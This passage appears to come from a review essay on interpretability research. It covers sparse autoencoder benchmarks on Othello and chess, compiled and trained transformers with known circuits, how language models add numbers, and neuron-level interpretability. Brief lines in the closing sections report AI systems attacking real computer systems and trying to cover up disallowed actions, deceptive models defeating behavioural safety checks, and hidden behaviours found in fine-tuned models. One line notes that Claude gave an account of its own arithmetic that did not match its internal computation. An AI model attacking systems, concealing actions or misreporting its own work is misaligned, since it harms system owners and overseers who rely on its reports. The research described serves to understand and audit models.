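SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 features looked equally good on the usual measures (the number of active features and how well the network ran on rebuilt activations), but the larger ones scored higher on the new measures, coverage and reconstruction. Some of this difference is expected, since coverage takes the best match and a larger SAE offers more candidates.

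SAEs can also be useful when their features don't match a list of known properties. Cao and colleagues tried eight types of SAE in their illegal-move detector, and several improved on the raw activations. The Gated SAE, which computes separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, did best, raising the AUROC from about 0.68 to about 0.75.

### When the answer key may be wrong

Scoring an SAE by coverage and reconstruction assumes that the true features are the ones a person would list. Edits to Othello-GPT show that it uses information about individual squares. It may also use combinations of squares, as many neurons in its later layers do, but finding those combinations doesn't raise an SAE's score unless they are on the list. A low score can therefore mean either that the SAE missed features the model uses or that the list doesn't match those features.

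The chess results illustrate both problems. Karvonen and colleagues included strategic properties such as forks, in which a piece attacks two others at once. The best SAE's coverage of forks was 0.38, but even a linear probe trained on labels reached only 0.68. The network may not represent forks linearly, or at all, so it is unclear how much the SAE missed. High scores can also mislead. Coverage was 0.96 for whether the player to move still has a queen, but an SAE on an untrained network scored 0.93, because this is easy to infer from the move list.

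*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) is more favourable to SAEs, concluding that they separate Othello-GPT's features better than linear probes, which mainly find whatever helps with classification. This is compatible with the nine matches out of 180 if the other SAE features correspond to something real other than the content of one square, but testing that would require a different set of known answers.

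*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* offers one candidate set of known answers. It provides a program that takes a board pattern and lists the neurons that respond to it, so other researchers can check whether their tools find the same neurons. But the decision trees behind the program leave many neurons undescribed, and the approach assumes that single neurons are the right units to look for.

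Researchers can remove doubt about the right answers by generating the activations themselves. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added about 20 of them together to make each artificial activation vector. Three types of SAE explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. A fourth type, TopK, recovered nearly all of them when every direction was equally common. Because the true directions are known, the failures must be due to the SAEs. However, the test assumes that activations are sums of a few directions, which may be only partly true of a real network.

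### Compiling a program into weights

Artificial activations have known features, but no network computes anything with them. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, presented a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer, so that the algorithm is known too. The programs use a language called RASP, whose operations correspond roughly to attention heads and MLPs. This one calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

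is_x = (tokens == "x")

prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)

frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)

The first line marks each x with a 1 and everything else with a 0. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions.

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

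In the compiled transformer, an MLP computes is_x from a lookup table. An attention head then attends equally to the selected positions and averages their is_x values. Of the 14 numbers in the residual stream at each position, twelve describe the input, one holds is_x and one holds the answer. Because the location of is_x is known, researchers can check whether an interpretability tool locates it correctly.

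Compiled weights differ from trained ones in ways that could make a tool look better or worse than it is. Most compiled weights are zero. Each variable has its own dimensions in the residual stream, whereas trained networks probably store many features in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. RASP also can't express how language models slightly raise or lower the probabilities of many tokens. Lindner and colleagues therefore call success on compiled models a minimum bar for a tool.

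To make the models more realistic, the researchers trained a matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The model above still worked almost perfectly with six dimensions instead of 14. But when they compressed a model built from a program that sorts numbers, its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals, even though nearly all its answers were correct. The compressed model seemed to store each item's target position as a single number, whereas the program had used a separate number for each possible position. The researchers could no longer rely on the program as an exact description of how the model worked.

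### Training a network to follow a program

For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained networks from random weights to follow a chosen algorithm. They assigned each step of the algorithm to a component of the network. During training, they replaced a step's values with its values for a different input, did the same with the activations of the matching component, and penalised any difference between the two outputs. For example, suppose the program above is given "xacx", but is_x is replaced with its values for "xxxa", which are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The program's last output changes from 1/2 to 3/4. When the activations of the component assigned to is_x are replaced with those for "xxxa", the network's last output should also become 3/4.

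Interchange intervention training on its own still allowed components with no assigned step to influence the answer. Gupta and colleagues fixed this by also swapping the activations of those components and penalising any change in the output. Their collection contains 86 networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a circuit that other researchers had proposed for a language task. In the example they plot, the weights are distributed much like those of a normally trained network.

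The networks still differ from naturally trained ones. Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs on them because each network performs a single small task and so, they reasoned, has too few features. Setting supposedly unused components to zero sometimes changed the output, although replacing them with their averages didn't. The gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, were also unusually small, which may have put tools that rely on them at a disadvantage.

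### Whether tool rankings carry over

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) ran the same circuit-finding methods on four language models and on a network trained as in InterpBench. In the task, a sentence names two people and says that one of them gives something to someone, and the model has to predict the other person's name.

Exact patching replaces the activation passing along one connection at a time with its value from a second input and measures the effect. Attribution patching estimates these effects from gradients, and a more careful version averages gradients at several points between the two inputs. The information flow routes method identifies components whose outputs resemble the next component's input, without intervening on the model.

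For the network with a known circuit, the score is the AUROC for distinguishing true connections from false ones. The true circuits in the language models are unknown, so their score is the average gap between the behaviour of the circuit found and that of the whole model, where lower is better.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 | Qwen-2.5 | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
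| Attribution patching, averaged gradients | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The methods' rankings on the known circuit only partly match their rankings on the language models. The best method on the known circuit also did very well on all four language models. But information flow routes did fairly well on the known circuit and worse than random on Gemma and Llama. Exact patching was worse than random on the known circuit and the best method on GPT-2. Across the ten methods tested on both, the rank correlation with the known-circuit scores is about 0.65 for Qwen and about zero for GPT-2.

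Some of the disagreement may come from the scoring, since a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour without containing the right connections. Mueller and colleagues also used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, and the comparison includes only one network with a known circuit. The ranking of methods is still changing, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes later entries to the same benchmark that did particularly well by combining several methods.

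Nobody seems to have published a comparison that ranks the same types of SAE on both board games and language models. Methods trained with labels beat SAEs in both settings, and Mueller and colleagues found SAE features no better than ordinary neurons for locating a chosen concept in language models. The agreement between the two settings is weak evidence that board games predict which SAE is best for language models, because labels would help on almost any such test.

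The rankings on language models are themselves unreliable. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scored seven types of SAE on eight measures and found that better reconstruction often didn't bring better results on the other measures. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked six of the benchmark's evaluations, partly using artificial activations with 16,384 known features from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). Two of the six could give an SAE worse scores the longer it trained. When Chanin trained four similar SAEs with three random seeds, each seed produced a different winner on several measures.

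## Whether the findings carry over to language models

Addition is the most direct test of whether findings from small networks carry over to language models, because researchers know in detail how small transformers add modulo a prime, and language models learn addition from ordinary text. The two tasks differ slightly. A language model has to answer 60 + 70 with 130, while a small transformer trained on addition modulo 113 has to answer 17, and language models mostly see numbers in decimal notation. Three teams have traced how language models add, and their accounts seem at first to conflict.

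### Waves with decimal periods

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which have between six and eight billion parameters. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. Every number in these sums is a single token, so the models don't have to put digits together.

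When they applied a Fourier transform to GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 360, most of the strength was in waves that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. The activations also changed steadily as the numbers grew from 0 to 99. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore described each number a with nine coordinates:

a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A circle combined with a steady climb makes a helix, so they call this a generalised helix.

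To check that the model uses the helix, they patched activations. If they overwrite GPT-J's vector for 22 in the prompt "22 + 59 =" with its vector for 36, the logit for 95 should rise. Over 100 such prompt pairs, patching in the real vector raised the logit for the new sum by 8.34 on average at the best layer. A vector rebuilt from the nine helix coordinates raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. A vector rebuilt from the nine directions that capture the most variance raised it by only 6.13, and a helix fitted to the numbers in a random order didn't work.

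According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J then adds by the Clock algorithm. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the equals sign. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and later MLPs convert that into logits. If the model compared angles as the modular-addition network does, and gave each period equal weight, four candidate answers to 36 + 59 would score as follows.

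| Candidate answer | Period 100 | Period 10 | Period 5 | Period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 4.00 |
| 94 | 0.998 | 0.809 | 0.309 | −1.000 | 1.12 |
| 85 | 0.809 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.81 |
| 195 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 4.00 |

The short periods rule out 94, but only the period of 100 counts against 85. None of the waves can separate 95 from 195, because all four periods divide 100. The model must also use the component that rises steadily with the number, or something else that tracks size. Modular addition doesn't have this problem, since numbers that differ by the modulus count as the same answer.

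A model could in principle add by moving along the straight line alone. Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that the line is too noisy for this and that waves improve accuracy, much as decimal digits give more exact answers than a slide rule. Their preliminary results suggest that GPT-J would be much less accurate if it used only the line.

The account is weaker at the level of neurons. When Kantamneni and Tegmark kept about 1% of GPT-J's neurons and fixed the rest at their averages, the model could still answer 80% of the prompts. When they also replaced the inputs to the kept neurons with fitted waves, performance fell to roughly 75% of what the real inputs gave. Nanda and colleagues made the equivalent replacement in the modular-addition network, and the loss barely changed. Kantamneni and Tegmark also could not isolate the step that multiplies sines and cosines, so the evidence for the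 Clock is that the model contains and uses its inputs and outputs. The helix for a + b had less effect in Llama than in the other two models, and they suspect this is because Llama has a different type of MLP.

### Heuristics and lookup tables

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3, and concluded that these models have no single algorithm for arithmetic. They patched one component at a time to find a circuit for each of the four basic operations in Llama3-8B. When they fixed everything outside the circuit at its average, the correct answer's logit, measured relative to the highest logit, kept 96% of the advantage it has in the full model. In the middle and late layers, only about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) mattered much.

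Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One neuron in layer 24 fires on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180. For "226 − 68 =", it slightly raises the logit of 158. Other neurons with different rules do the same, and together they make 158 the highest logit. Nikankin and colleagues wrote a program that compares the prompts that most activate a neuron with those a proposed heuristic covers. It classed 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation as heuristics. The criterion is fairly lenient, because an overlap of just over 60% with any heuristic on the list is enough.

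The two accounts may largely describe the same neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to the neurons' inputs, while Nikankin and colleagues looked at their outputs. If the input is a wave of period 10 that peaks when the sum ends in 5, and the activation function suppresses low values, the neuron will fire mainly for sums that end in 5 or a nearby digit, which could look like a heuristic about last digits. The dispute over matrices and cosets in permutation networks had a similar cause. It ended when Wu and colleagues worked out how the neurons fit together, and nobody has done this for addition in a language model.

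Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, came closer by tracing connections between parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by Anthropic. They trained a replacement for its MLPs that uses 30 million sparsely active features, and followed how these features influence one another on a given prompt. For 36 + 59, they found two paths that run in parallel:

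- The approximate path combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and concludes that the sum is near 92.
- The exact path combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and concludes that the sum ends in 5.

Claude added the two numbers using two paths. One estimated the sum at about 92, and the other found its exact last digit, 5, using features that work like entries in a lookup table for adding single digits. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which doesn't match either path.

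The lookup feature for 6 and 9 also turned up in text with no written sum. Claude can date a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* to 1995 by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6-and-9 feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

| | Models | Main intervention | Share explained |
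|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | Replace a number's activations with a fitted helix | 86% of the effect of the real activations |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama3-8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Fix everything outside the circuit at its average | 96% of the correct answer's relative logit |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Suppress or swap features | Individual examples only |

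The percentages aren't comparable, because the 86% concerns how the model represents one of the numbers and the 96% concerns which components it needs. Neither measures how much of the algorithm researchers understand.

### How much of modular addition survives

The way small transformers represent numbers carries over best to language models. Both store numbers as waves of a few frequencies, and both have neurons that respond periodically to the two inputs. But the frequencies in small transformers varied with the random seed, whereas those in language models follow from decimal notation.

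It is less clear that the multiplication of waves carries over. Claude's exact path looks like stored answers, the method that grokking replaced in the modular-addition network. The two results may be compatible, since there are only 100 pairs of final digits and, by Nanda and colleagues' reasoning about grokking, so few may be easy enough to memorise. But Lindsey and colleagues' method also rewrites a model's computation in terms of features that are rarely active, so it might make a smooth calculation look like a table. Kantamneni and Tegmark's method has the opposite bias, since they chose a family of waves and tested how well it fit.

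Repeating sequences are the nearest thing in everyday language to modular addition. Four months after October is February, for example, because 10 + 4 is 2 modulo 12. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. The language model therefore reuses its method for ordinary numbers, even though the small network's solution, here a clock with 12 marks, would fit these questions. A set of 28 neurons in layer 18 uses waves to compute the sum. To change the answer by editing the waves, the researchers had to multiply the edit by ten, and they suspect that these features alone can't fully override what later layers compute.

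The periodic representation also doesn't guarantee a general method. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026), accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits despite better internal representations of quantities such as the last digit. According to the paper, longer numbers test both representing the number and applying the procedure, so the failure doesn't show which ability broke down. The modular-addition network is never tested this way because its inputs have a fixed length.

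### Neurons with one main job

People who doubt that findings from synthetic tasks carry over to language models assume that language models are much messier inside than small networks. Many researchers believed this because single neurons in language models seemed to respond to unrelated things. Superposition was the usual explanation and a main reason for building sparse autoencoders. Several results from 2026 suggest that the neurons are easier to understand than those researchers believed.

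Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of SAE features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, made the claim that drew the most attention. It estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures turn out to be one concept that grew during training. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

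Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before it no longer matters. If "related" is defined broadly enough, almost any neuron will count as doing one job. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, gives two sceptical reactions to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

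*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by Goodfire, has more definite measurements. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a short description of what each neuron does. A second model that read the description was 95% accurate at telling random text from passages in which the neuron fires. This test is fairly easy, because random text is often about something else. In a harder test, simulating the neuron's strong activations token by token from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

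In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, studied what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of sampled cases. When the researchers switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers, they found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

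The parts of a language model may be about as readable as those of a small network, and in one respect they may be more readable. Cammarata contrasts Qwen with a one-layer language model from 2023, whose median neuron scored 0 out of 14 because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. But the small model was trained on text, and the raters used different tools, so the contrast is not evidence about networks trained on synthetic tasks.

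Being able to interpret a model's parts also isn't enough to understand its mechanism. Nikankin and colleagues could label 91% of the important arithmetic neurons, and took this as evidence that no single algorithm does the arithmetic. ARC had the same difficulty with its 432-parameter network.

Language models also have many more parts to explain than small networks do. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The whole modular-addition network has 512 neurons. The number needed also rose with model size in the other three families of ordinary models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1. These figures weaken the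 idea that language models are tangled in a way that small networks aren't, but the difference in scale is still very large.

### The case against synthetic tasks

Addition should have been the easiest result to carry over, because researchers knew the small network's algorithm down to individual neurons, language models do nearly the same task, and every answer is easy to check. Yet researchers have confirmed little more than that numbers have periodic representations in language models, and they still disagree about how the models get from 36 and 59 to 95. If researchers can learn this little from the best-understood mechanism in the field about a language model doing almost the same task, they should expect to learn even less from Othello boards and brackets about whether a model is deceiving its users. Sharkey and colleagues' "streetlight" complaint also applies, since researchers did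 not choose modular addition at random.

Studying small networks also takes time away from other research, and some of the people who did this work have moved on. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". The team now tries to solve problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, and judges its progress by experiments. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition described above, and Bilal Chughtai, who led the work on permutation groups, helped write the announcement. By the team's new standard, explaining a small network is worthwhile only if it helps to solve one of those problems.

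Anthropic's team made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully and now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators need to find out why. The team still lists basic science among its directions.

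The question remains open despite the field's change of priorities. In a November 2026 review, Barez and colleagues treat pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six research orientations with different goals and trade-offs. The others include studying how models learn and having models interpret themselves. They consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the important failures that behavioural tests miss. But they also say that behavioural safety measures aren't robust to deceptive models, which is the main reason researchers wanted a full understanding.

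### What small networks are still good for

The argument from opportunity cost is the hardest to answer, because it could be right even if every finding about small networks is true. It is weaker against work that needs few resources and exposes mistakes quickly. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT encodes the board nonlinearly, and Nanda overturned this on the same network by relabelling the discs. Researchers took about two years to resolve the dispute over permutation groups, and they had hundreds of trained networks on which to test each theory. A wrong explanation of a language model can go uncorrected for much longer, because researchers often have nothing exact to test it against.

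Small networks also allow tests that cover every input. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) trained models on modular arithmetic written in artificial languages and recorded the MLP's activations for every pair of numbers. The models still solved the task when the researchers kept only the average activation and five Fourier components, and the models needed those components to perform well. Kantamneni and Tegmark's patching experiment, by comparison, averaged results across 100 pairs of prompts. Despite its complete coverage, the 2026 experiment doesn't show that models use the same frequencies or the same full circuit for both languages.

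Knowing exactly what a change inside the network should do is just as useful when studying a language model. Lindsey and colleagues could predict that the year should change to 1998 because arithmetic has fixed rules. Addition in Claude is a synthetic task in this sense, although Claude learned it from ordinary text. Researchers can therefore use problems with known answers to study real models as well as toy networks.

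Some methods and ideas have also carried over from small transformers to language models. Kantamneni and Tegmark took the Clock hypothesis from Nanda and colleagues, but cautioned that the Clock may be only one of several methods that a language model uses, because one-layer transformers can also add with the Pizza algorithm. Balcells and colleagues built on Shai and colleagues' work with small transformers when they searched for belief states in language models.

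These examples are mostly about understanding models, and there is less evidence that work on synthetic tasks has made a deployed model safer. The neuron research has made more progress towards safer deployed models without using such tasks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had been trained further.

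ARC defends *AlgZoo* by arguing that tiny networks are a necessary first step. This argument is persuasive if the goal is full understanding, but it won't convince the teams that have given up that goal for now.

Synthetic data could also help test the claims about neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire's results rest on, because an explanation is most valuable when it predicts what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. One suggested test is to generate a random process with hidden states, show a model a list of its observations, and have the model predict the next one. Researchers could then check whether descriptions of neurons based on ordinary text still predict when those neurons fire.
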